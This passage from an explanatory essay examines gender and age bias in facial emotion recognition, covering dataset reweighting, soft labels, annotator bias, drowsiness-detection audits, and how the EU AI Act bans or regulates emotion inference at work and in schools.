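Gaya-Morey's team tried the age weights on AffectNet, with ages estimated by MiVOLO, and tested three networks on posed photographs. These are the average F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

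| Network | Children: before / after | Adults: before / after | Aged 60 and over: before / after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.8 / 75.7 | 83.1 / 80.4 | 73.3 / 76.2 |
| Swin Transformer | 74.4 / 75.9 | 82.6 / 84.2 | 75.4 / 80.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 78.1 / 77.0 | 84.5 / 85.2 | 75.3 / 81.4 |

For ConvNeXt, the gap between adults and older people fell from 9.2 points to 3.8. Most of the improvement came from older people's neutral faces, which the unweighted model often misclassified as angry or sad. MobileNetV3's gap also shrank by more than half, but nearly half of that reduction came from worse results for adults. Results for children improved only with the Swin Transformer.

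The size of the age gap is less certain than the improvement. All the older test faces came from one dataset, FACES, which supplied 114 images for each expression except surprise, for which it had none. The adult faces came from five datasets, so the measured gap combines the effect of age with differences between datasets.

The team also tried two additions to the weights. One made the network predict age as a second task, and the other gave it the person's age as an input. With ConvNeXt, each combination helped older people slightly less than the weights alone. The second also requires the age of everyone it analyses.

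### New faces, real and synthetic

Targeted collection is the only one of these remedies that adds real people. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues offer a way to plan it, which compares a dataset with the population that will use the system. Their similarity measure adds up the smaller of the two shares for each group:

*S* = Σ min(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ).

If 7% of the training faces are over 60 and the system is for a care home where everyone is over 60, *S* is 0.07. Adding another 10,000 faces of students would lower *S*.

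Redividing existing data can make tests more precise, but it adds no new faces. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of AffectNet test faces aged 70 or over from 27 to 1,061, the total stayed at 3,366, and the number in the training set fell from 3,339 to 1,826. If a model's true recall for this group is 60%, the margin of error is about 18 points with 27 test faces and about 3 points with 1,061.

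Synthetic faces can fill the gaps cheaply, without photographing anyone. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, describe one such collection, EmoNet-Face-HQ, which has 2,500 portraits from image generators. They note that labels on real faces are expensive to collect and raise data-protection questions.

But people still have to judge which emotions a synthetic face shows. Four psychology experts rated each portrait on 40 emotions, and the average weighted kappa between two experts was only 0.20. An image generator may also have learned to draw women as happy and men as angry from the same kind of internet pictures that other datasets use. *Chehre* (2026), a video dataset of synthetic faces, leaves the effect of apparent gender and age on perceived expression to future studies.

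### Pulling together faces with the same movements

Balanced data can still carry biased labels. Chen and Joo had shown that relabelling ExpW nearly removed a model's gender gap for happiness, but they consider changing labels intrusive and warn that training on falsified data may have legal implications. Their alternative leaves the labels alone and adds a second goal to the training:

1. OpenFace detects which action units are present in each training image. For happiness, these are AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU12 (raised lip corners).
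2. Within each batch, the method forms triplets of images. The first two have the same action units, and the third has different ones.
3. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The triplet loss is above zero unless the first image is closer to the second than to the third by a set margin.
4. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the triplet loss. A larger λ lets the model depart further from the labels.

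For images *i*, *j* and *k*, with representations *f*, the triplet loss is

max(‖*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ‖² − ‖*f*ᵢ − *f*ₖ‖² + α, 0).

Suppose *i* is a smiling man labelled "not happy", *j* is a smiling woman labelled "happy", and *k* is a man who isn't smiling. If the squared distance is 3 between the two smiling people and 1 between the two men, and the margin α is 0.5, the loss is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Training moves the smiling man towards the smiling woman. Once the distances are 0.5 and 2, the loss is zero. The two smiling faces now look similar to the network's final layer, which makes it harder to give them different answers. (The paper's description in words swaps the two distances, but its formula has them the right way round.)

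Chen and Joo compared this method with four existing ones. Uniform confusion trains the representation until a gender classifier does no better than chance. Gradient projection removes the part of each training step that would help predict gender. Domain discriminative training treats each combination of gender and expression as a separate class, and domain independent training gives each gender its own final classifier.

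They tested all of them on posed faces from the Chicago Face Database, with equal shares of happy (or angry) women and men. These are the gender gaps in how often a model predicted the emotion, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations for ResNet-50:

| Method | Happiness, ResNet-50 | Happiness, MobileNetV2 | Anger, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.059 ± 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.064 ± 0.020 |
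| Uniform confusion | 0.046 ± 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.044 ± 0.025 |
| Gradient projection | 0.036 ± 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.031 ± 0.031 |
| Domain discriminative | 0.076 ± 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.041 ± 0.051 |
| Domain independent | 0.029 ± 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.021 ± 0.018 |
| Chen and Joo's method | 0.006 ± 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.018 ± 0.039 |

The fall from 0.059 to 0.006 is the best result in the table and is probably real despite the small number of runs. For anger, the lead over domain independent training (0.018 against 0.021) is far too small to be meaningful.

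Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero. With a standard deviation of 0.020, a typical run of the corrected happiness model still favoured one gender by one or two percentage points. Chen and Joo define the anger gap as an absolute value, but a standard deviation of 0.039 around a mean of 0.018 is almost impossible for five numbers that can't be negative. They probably averaged signed gaps for anger too.

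The results tables don't give accuracy, which is a bigger omission because a model that called a random 36% of faces happy would also have a gender gap of about zero.

The method assumes that the action unit detector makes the same kinds of error, equally often, for women and men. If OpenFace missed a fifth of men's smiles and none of women's, the triplet loss would pull the representations of those smiling men towards those of unsmiling faces, and the model would learn to miss their smiles too. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the kinds of error could still differ, and for AU4 (lowered brows) the accuracies were also unequal at first.

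The method also assumes that the chosen action units contain everything relevant to the label. A faint smile and a broad grin both count as "AU12 present", so the method pulls their representations together even though an unbiased annotator might label them differently. Chen and Joo tested the method only for gender.

### Training on split votes

Soft labels address a different problem: a majority vote discards information about how annotators disagreed. Suppose ten annotators label a face, and six call it neutral, three call it sad and one calls it angry. One model gives these labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and another gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

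| Prediction | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 | −(0.6 ln 0.90 + 0.3 ln 0.07 + 0.1 ln 0.03) = 1.21 |
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | −ln 0.60 = 0.51 | −(0.6 ln 0.60 + 0.3 ln 0.30 + 0.1 ln 0.10) = 0.90 |

The confident model scores better against the majority label, but the soft label favors the model that matches the votes. The soft loss can't go below 0.90 on this face because the votes contain that much uncertainty. The amount above this minimum, 0.31 for the confident model, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far a prediction is from the annotators' answers.

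*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on one set of object photographs and two sets of texts. Soft labels raised accuracy on one text dataset from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but its results table shows reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%.

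Ohman and Koufakou found a trade-off between hard and soft labels on their Hemingway sentences. Their hard labels included every emotion that any annotator chose, rather than the majority choice. Hard labels gave the best F1 score (0.616, against 0.607 for soft labels weighted by intensity), but the soft labels matched the annotators' votes better, with a loss of 0.548 against 0.681. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference in F1 could easily be due to chance.

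The most detailed recent results for faces concern calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident on average but right 72% of the time is off by 0.08. In *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) trained the same network on DFEW's film clips twice, once with the proportions of each clip's ten votes, as in an ordinary soft label, and once with the vote counts.

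Training on the proportions of annotator votes teaches a network what split to predict but not how certain to be of it. With votes of 1, 2 and 7, the KL divergence is zero if the model predicts those shares, whether it treats them as a rough guess or as nearly certain. A loss based on vote counts distinguishes the two cases. Accuracy was nearly the same with proportions (71.6%) and counts (71.8%), but calibration error fell from 0.052 with proportions to 0.036 with counts.

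Four public models had calibration errors between 0.094 and 0.158, and the best was 76.0% accurate. They use different networks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of soft labels. Wang and colleagues also let their system decline to classify a clip. Its error rate was about 28% on all clips and 19% when it declined the riskiest fifth. It declined most often on disgust and fear, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether it did so more for some ages or for one gender.

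Training on majority labels may bring some of the benefits of training on vote shares. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained five networks on FERPlus majority labels and measured the uncertainty of each network's predictions for each face. The average uncertainty correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.657. A single network trained on the vote shares did only slightly better, at 0.671.

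*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying comments, found that adjusting a trained model's probabilities recovered most of the annotators' label distribution. That adjustment must still be learned from some annotators' votes, whereas label smoothing needs none because it moves a fixed share of probability from the majority label to the others. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that studies of soft labels rarely include label smoothing, so the case for paying for many votes is incomplete, and this criticism applies to Singh and colleagues.

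### Why the shared bias survives

Hosseini and colleagues suggest soft labels as one way to reduce annotation bias. A majority vote can enlarge that bias, and soft labels can prevent this. If annotators call a slight smile happy 45% of the time on a man and 55% of the time on a woman, a majority vote labels only the woman happy, while the soft targets stay near 0.45 and 0.55.

Training with the soft loss leaves the 10-point gap in place, because that loss is lowest when the model predicts the annotators' vote shares exactly. A perfectly trained model would reproduce the bias and still be very well calibrated against their votes.

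Models of individual annotators keep more information, because they predict how each person would label an image. *QuMATL* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) gives each annotator a "query", a list of learned numbers that determines which parts of the image the network uses for that person. The loss is the sum of the annotators' separate cross-entropy losses. The team tests whether pairs of simulated annotators agree about as often as the real pairs do. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning* (2025) compares this approach with three others, including one that gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each true category.

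A single confusion matrix can show that an annotator often labels neutral faces as happy, but not that they do so mainly for women. Representing that gender bias requires a separate matrix for each gender. A query-based model could learn the bias without separate matrices, but if most annotators share it, averaging their simulated answers reproduces it. Deciding which annotators are right requires outside evidence, such as expert action unit codes.

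### When the test labels are biased

A test with biased labels can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men show a happy expression. Annotators label 450 women "happy", including 50 who aren't showing it, and only 350 men, missing 50 who are. One model reproduces these labels exactly, while a corrected model identifies every expression correctly. Scored against the annotators' labels, the first model gets 100% and the corrected model gets 95%.

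| Model | Standard | Accuracy | Recall, women | Recall, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased | Annotators' labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrected | Annotators' labels | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| Biased | Actual expressions | 95% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Corrected | Actual expressions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The biased model satisfies equal opportunity when the test uses the annotators' labels, while the corrected model fails by 11 points, so a developer who relied on this test would reject the correction.

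Annotators do make such errors where researchers know the intended emotion and can check. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analysed 1,001 written descriptions of events, each by a person who had been given an emotion to write about. Five outside annotators then guessed the emotion. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for descriptions by men and 23.6% for those by women. A classifier's score against those guesses would partly measure how well it repeated the annotators' mistakes. The descriptions contain no faces, so these error rates don't carry over to photographs.

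Developers can test facial emotion models on posed expressions or on images that FACS coders have checked. Neither works equally well for every group. Chen and Joo's classifier put only 26 of the Chicago database's 1,207 photographs above age 40, so the team couldn't use the database to study age. A posed test is also a poor measure of how well a model reads faint, everyday expressions. For now, the best approach is probably to run both kinds of test and investigate any model whose ranking changes between them.

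### Better collection and its costs

Self-reported gender and age are better than a classifier's guesses for finding out which people a system fails. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), an audit of vision-language models (which take both images and text), lists as limitations that one of its image sources had only predicted ages and genders and the other had only two gender categories. For studying annotators, however, apparent gender is the relevant variable, because they react to how a person looks. Ideally, a dataset would record both self-reports and apparent gender.

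Ohman and Koufakou recommend that datasets report who the annotators were, which answers are missing and how much the annotators disagreed. Their own three annotators were all women in their mid-twenties with similar training, yet they labelled very differently, so a short list of demographic facts won't fully explain disagreement. Publishing each annotator's age and gender could also identify individuals in a team of 13.

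Releasing individual votes takes little extra work once a team has collected them, but many teams don't release them. Of the three film-clip datasets that Wang and colleagues used, only DFEW has published vote counts for each clip, and these counts don't show how each annotator voted. Even with anonymous annotator IDs, one annotator would have to label about 390 smiling faces of each gender for a 10-point gender difference in their labels to be reliably detected. In AMER, the video dataset built for QuMATL, ten annotators each gave roughly 1,000 labels across all emotions and three others each gave over 5,000, so only those three might have labelled enough smiling faces.

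The main expense is collecting the votes. Niu and colleagues paid online participants an average of $11.60 an hour. At that rate, and assuming five seconds per face, one label for each of AffectNet's 440,000 hand-labelled images would cost about $7,000, and ten labels about $71,000. A company could afford that, but it is a lot for a university group. A cheaper plan is to collect ten votes for each image in a random tenth of the set and use them to estimate how reliable the labels on the other images are.

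Showing annotators the whole scene can bring their labels closer to what the people pictured felt, but it creates a mismatch if the model receives only the cropped face. A child blowing out candles may be labeled "happy" because of the candles, which the crop removes. One solution is to label the crop first and the full scene afterwards, and to publish both labels. Showing the full scene can also compromise privacy, since the background may reveal a home, a school or other people.

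A "cannot tell" option lets annotators record uncertainty separately from neutrality. AMER's annotators could answer "unknown" or "other", and Hu's could mark gender as uncertain, which they did mainly for children under three and covered faces. How researchers handle these answers matters just as much. In the Hemingway study, leaving out one annotator's blanks raised the F1 agreement with a colleague from 0.08 to 0.39. But if annotators answer "cannot tell" more often about old people, dropping every uncertain face removes people from a group that the dataset already underrepresents.

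Consent is the hardest of these problems to solve with money. Someone who posted a party photograph didn't agree to its use as training data, and a researcher who contacts them to ask their age and gender then holds more personal information than before. Recruiting volunteers allows proper consent and self-reports, but brings back the small samples and posed expressions of laboratory datasets.

### Language models as annotators

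Models that read text or images could provide many labels at little cost, and some now agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Hallmen and colleagues tested eleven open vision-language models on the generated portraits, using the five emotions on which experts agreed most. When the models wrote out their ratings, their average weighted kappa with an individual expert was 0.425, against 0.468 between two experts. When the team instead asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability of "yes" as the rating, the models' average kappa rose to 0.553.

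The wording of the prompt can therefore decide the result. The commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with a prompt that required exactly 25 emotions per face and 0.432 with one that didn't. The method behind the higher figures still needs some human labels, because the team used human ratings to convert the probabilities into scores. On real photographs, the gain was small and inconsistent.

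High agreement with annotators includes agreement with their biases. A model that had learned to rate women's smiles as happier would match biased raters better than one that hadn't. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here compared a language model's emotion labels for women and men showing the same action units, although Chen and Joo's analysis would work as well on a model's labels as on a person's.

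Asking a model to answer as an older person is a poor substitute for recruiting one. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) had 17 models rate how pleasant 900 images were, with and without instructions to answer as a young, middle-aged or older adult. The images include scenes and objects as well as people, and the ratings describe the viewer's reaction rather than the emotion on a face.

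Without an age instruction, the models' ratings closely followed the human averages (median correlation 0.89). The changes they made for age were mostly wrong. After the team adjusted for how pleasant each image was, the correlation between the models' age differences and the real ones was between −0.03 and 0.09, while the highest correlation possible with the human data was about 0.60. On 54 pleasant images with sensitive content, the models lowered their ratings by 0.85 points when answering as older people, but actual older participants rated the images 0.44 points higher than younger ones did. Only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or over, but the match was still poor when the team counted everyone over 50 as older.

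The models' age differences resembled each other (an average correlation of 0.43) much more than they resembled people's. The models therefore tend to make the same mistakes, so polling several of them is not like polling several independent annotators. Inoshita and Ueno cite earlier work in which emotion labels from language models failed to reproduce the spread of human answers, which a soft label is supposed to record.

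A more modest use is to have the model check people's work. Niu and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest a shorter list of likely emotions before people labelled a text, and then to flag doubtful human labels. They report less work for annotators and better training results. For faces, flagging would be most useful if the flagged images went to more annotators. If the model's label replaced the human ones, the dataset would have the model's biases instead of the annotators', and nobody has yet measured the model's biases as carefully.

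## Where the predictions are used and how the law treats them

A wrong label harms someone only when another person or a machine acts on it, so the effect of a gender or age gap depends on how the predictions are used. Driver monitoring has the best measurements, although it mostly detects tiredness rather than emotion. For job interviews, classrooms and elder care, researchers have measured errors on test images but have rarely studied how those errors affect decisions about people.

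### Driver monitoring

Some cars have a camera that watches the driver for long eye closures, repeated yawning and a nodding head. Since July 2024, new vehicles sold in the European Union have needed a drowsiness and attention warning. The rule doesn't require a camera, and many systems analyse steering instead.

In November 2026, the company Catalink described an audit of six camera-based drowsiness detection models, five public and one its own. According to ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, the test set had about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets, half showing alert drivers and half drowsy ones. Five annotators labelled each driver's apparent gender and ethnicity, glasses and facial hair, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The team ran each model on both the full camera frame and the cropped face, for a total of 12 configurations.

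| Comparison | Significant gaps | Usual direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 8 of 12 | Better detection for men in 7 |
| Glasses and no glasses | 10 of 12 | Worse detection for glasses wearers in 9 |
| Facial hair and none | 11 of 12 | Better detection for bearded drivers in 9 |

The widest gaps were by ethnicity. The most worrying gender result was that one model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not show. Two other models looked fair mainly because their accuracy was close to chance.

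Those miss rates are for single images, and a car's camera takes many. If errors on three successive images were independent, the model would miss all three for about 3% of drowsy women and 0.3% of drowsy men. Both risks would be much lower than for a single image, but the risk for women would be about nine times the risk for men, up from twice. Real errors are not independent, because the same reflection on a pair of glasses can spoil every image.

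Facial hair complicates the gender result, since nearly all bearded drivers are men. Suppose a model detects 85% of drowsy bearded men and 75% of all other drowsy drivers, and half the drowsy men have beards. It would detect 80% of drowsy men and 75% of drowsy women, even though it does equally well on women and clean-shaven men. Comparing women with clean-shaven men would show how much of the gap remains without bearded drivers.

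A beard doesn't make tiredness easier to see, so Catalink's team suspects that the models learned irrelevant patterns from their training data. *Driver Drowsiness Detection on the Edge* (Lamprou, Christodoulou and Avgerinakis, 2026), a set of slides by Catalink researchers, reports results consistent with this suspicion. Two models scored a perfect 1.00 on one dataset but 0.55 and 0.65 on a set of yawning images, where guessing would score about 0.5. Cropping to the face and adjusting the contrast raised the second model's score to 0.96.

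The audit had no age category. Older drivers may still do worse indirectly, because more of them wear glasses. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review, found too little variety in age and gender among participants in drowsiness studies. Only 47% of the studies that monitored drivers' behaviour reported including people with glasses.

A smaller audit found the opposite gender gap. Grzelak and Brandao (2021), in *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, tested a model that uses blinks to classify ten-minute videos as alert, "low vigilant" or drowsy. It correctly classified 57.5% of men's videos and 70.4% of women's. Beards, shaded eyes and hands touching the face may have disturbed its blink detection, which extracted about twice as many usable blink sequences per woman as per man.

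But the dataset had only nine women, with three videos each, so 70.4% is 19 of 27 videos. Its margin of error is at least 17 points, and the whole gap could be chance. The two audits used different models and data, and a carmaker can't use either to predict which gender its own system will work less well for.

Neither audit links a missed alert to a crash. Grzelak and Brandao also describe how employers and insurers might use the scores. In US trucking, managers already use electronic records of working hours to challenge drivers who say they are tired. Managers could use drowsiness scores the same way, and if a model misses more drowsy women, it would more often wrongly score a woman as alert when she asks for a break. False alarms could raise a driver's insurance premium or give the insurer a reason to reject a claim. The pressure from working-hour records is documented, but these uses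 of drowsiness scores are a forecast.

### Why closed eyes are easier to verify than anger

Annotators can see whether an eyelid covers the pupil and count the frames from when the eye closes until it reopens. A yawn also has a visible start and end. Annotators can therefore settle most disagreements about these and other visible activities by replaying the video, but they cannot do the same for anger.

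Drowsiness is harder to see than a closed eye. In the dataset that Grzelak and Brandao used, people filmed themselves, mostly indoors in front of a screen, and reported how sleepy they felt. If one group tends to understate its sleepiness, the model learns a different threshold for that group even when the eye movements are the same. Grzelak and Brandao want researchers to measure drowsiness with sensors or physical examinations instead, but there is no agreed test of that kind for anger.

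Bias can also enter before the software judges tiredness, because it first has to find the eye, and glasses or a shadow can make an open eye look closed. Eyelids often droop with age, so a fixed threshold for eye closure could produce more false alarms for older drivers. Comparing each driver's face with how it looks when they are alert might help, but neither audit tested the effect of age or this remedy.

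### Interviews, classrooms and care

An employer might use software to score recorded interviews for positive expression. In Chen and Joo's test, the uncorrected model favoured women by 5.7 points. A gap that size would give a woman about 34 extra "happy" seconds in a ten-minute interview scored once a second. An older applicant could get a lower score while just listening, because one of Gaya-Morey's networks often misclassified older people's neutral faces as angry or sad.

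A shortlist can turn a small difference in average scores into a larger difference in interview rates. If two equally large groups of applicants differ by 0.2 standard deviations in average score (an invented figure) and the employer invites the top 10% of all applicants, about 11.8% of the favoured group and 8.3% of the other group get an interview. Errors on photographs have been measured, but none of the studies described here followed them through to a hiring decision, so lost jobs remain a plausible risk.

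In a classroom, a teacher might use software to identify students who look bored. DAiSEE contains only adults, so a school using a model trained on it would be applying it to an age group missing from the training data. A child who frowns in concentration could get a reputation for not paying attention. Although the problems with DAiSEE's labels are documented, there is no documentation of the effect on a child's marks or treatment.

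In elder care, the most serious error may be classifying a resident's face as neutral when she has dementia and is in pain but unable to say so. Grzelak and Brandao cite a 2019 study in which facial analysis software was less accurate on older adults with dementia. Wrinkles can also make a calm face look angry or sad, so the software might lead staff to treat a calm resident as agitated. Measuring the harm would require following residents' treatment as well as testing the software.

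### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, forbids companies from selling or using AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system has a medical or safety purpose (*Article 5*, 2024).

The lawmakers gave their reasons in an introductory paragraph, the European Commission's *Recital 44*. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, because expressions vary across cultures and situations and within one person. They listed its main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Scowling when not angry is an example of poor specificity. They also warned of discriminatory outcomes, without mentioning gender or age, and of the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students.

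CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explains that a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but that the ban doesn't cover using voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. Unreliability alone can't explain this limit, since the technology is no more accurate on customers. The difference is that the employer has power over the employees' jobs.

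*Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, does not count pain or fatigue as emotions because they are physical states, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines on the ban contain the same exclusion. A transport company can therefore use a camera to detect fatigue from a lorry driver's closed eyes. If it uses the same camera to infer anger, the ban applies unless the company can rely on the safety exception.

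The Commission wants authorities to read the exceptions narrowly. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that they don't cover general wellbeing, so an employer can't use them to justify software that detects burnout or depression. According to CMS, the ban also covers emotion recognition in recruitment and student admission tests. In a care home, the ban protects the carers but not the residents, who are usually neither employees nor students.

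These details come from guidelines that the German regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, describes as non-binding. A court could interpret the ban differently.

The guidelines also say that detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the software concludes from it that the person is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. An office door that opens for a smile might therefore fall outside the ban if its software infers nothing about mood. It could still lock out some age groups more than others, since Hu's audit found that the detection rate for facial movements varied with age.

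### Which duties apply in December 2026

Emotion recognition remains legal in many places outside work and education, but the AI Act puts it on a list of high-risk uses. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems:

| Rule | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
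| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

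The Act's duties for high-risk systems include finding, preventing and correcting biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. This duty addresses skewed training data most directly, but it doesn't apply yet. It will also cover consumer products. *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, from heise online, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, smartwatch systems are high-risk if they detect feelings from data such as heart rate.

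Systems lawfully on sale before the deadline are also exempt from the new duties, unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that sells the first unit of an emotion recognition system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after the deadline. Systems for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030. A model trained on too few older people's faces could therefore stay on sale for years.

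Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, whoever uses the system must tell people that it is operating, except in some criminal investigations. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the notice needn't explain the purpose. A customer may learn that a shop analyses faces without learning that the software makes more mistakes on people her age. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

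The July regulation also lets more companies process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This helps developers test for bias related to ethnicity and health. EU data protection law does not include gender and age in its specially protected categories, so its restriction on processing sensitive data never prevented developers from testing for gaps by gender or age.

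Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to driver monitoring in cars, because vehicle safety law is among the product laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The European Union intends to write equivalent requirements into those laws "in due course". ALFIE expects the Act to make developers test driver monitoring for discrimination, but until those requirements are added, the Act doesn't directly require a carmaker to run the kind of test that found a model missed twice as many drowsy women as men.

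### What companies withdrew and what remains

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering emotion analysis to new customers of its Azure Face service, which other companies build into their own software. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. At the same time, Microsoft removed predictions of gender, age and smiling.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives three reasons for dropping emotion analysis: it raises privacy concerns, emotions have no agreed definition, and the link between expression and feeling cannot be generalised across uses, regions and demographic groups. The third reason includes differences by gender and age, but the announcement gives no error rates for either.

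The withdrawal was partial. Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft kept the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for people with visual impairments. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* cautioned that the company was ending open-ended access, not all use. Microsoft also continued to offer face detection with landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, which customers could use to build their own emotion classifiers.

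In a May 2022 open letter, the campaign group Fight for the Future asked Zoom to stop developing emotion tracking, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore*.

Removing one specialised service matters less now that general-purpose models can describe the expression in a photograph. An employer could ask such a model whether an applicant looks enthusiastic without buying an emotion recognition product. The European Union's ban probably still applies in this case. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban covers employers who use a system as well as the companies that supply it.

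### Repair or prohibition

People who favour repairing these systems can point to measured improvements. Weighting training faces by age more than halved one network's gap between adults and older people. Lamprou and colleagues consider varied training data the most important factor in making drowsiness detection work on real roads. Human interviewers also judge faces and have their own biases. Developers can test a model on thousands of faces before anyone relies on it.

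Opponents can still object that these improvements bring predictions closer to annotators' labels or posed expressions, neither of which establishes what a person feels. A system that detected every scowl correctly and labeled it as anger would still mislabel people who were only concentrating. Balanced data could make that error equally common for women and men without reducing the overall error rate.

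One possible reply is that the face alone is only weakly linked to emotion, and that adding voice, context or a person's usual expression could strengthen the link. Researchers could test this against people's own reports, separately by gender and age, though self-reports have errors too. But a system that used this extra information would have to record more about each worker or student, which makes the privacy objection stronger.

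Some opponents would ban these uses even if the predictions were accurate. *Teaching without emotions*, an analysis of the ban in education, argues that turning students' emotions into information for the institution creates surveillance that students can hardly contest. On this view, a more accurate system could be worse, because students would find it harder to keep their feelings private. The argument is weaker when people choose to use a tool and decide who sees the result.

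I think there is a good case for repairing a dataset when the system trained on it predicts something visible or independently measurable. An app that tells a blind user that someone is smiling has to detect that movement equally well on young and old faces, and more varied data can help. An interview tool meant to detect enthusiasm needs evidence that it identifies what applicants feel and that the feeling predicts job performance, and more photographs of older women would not provide that evidence.
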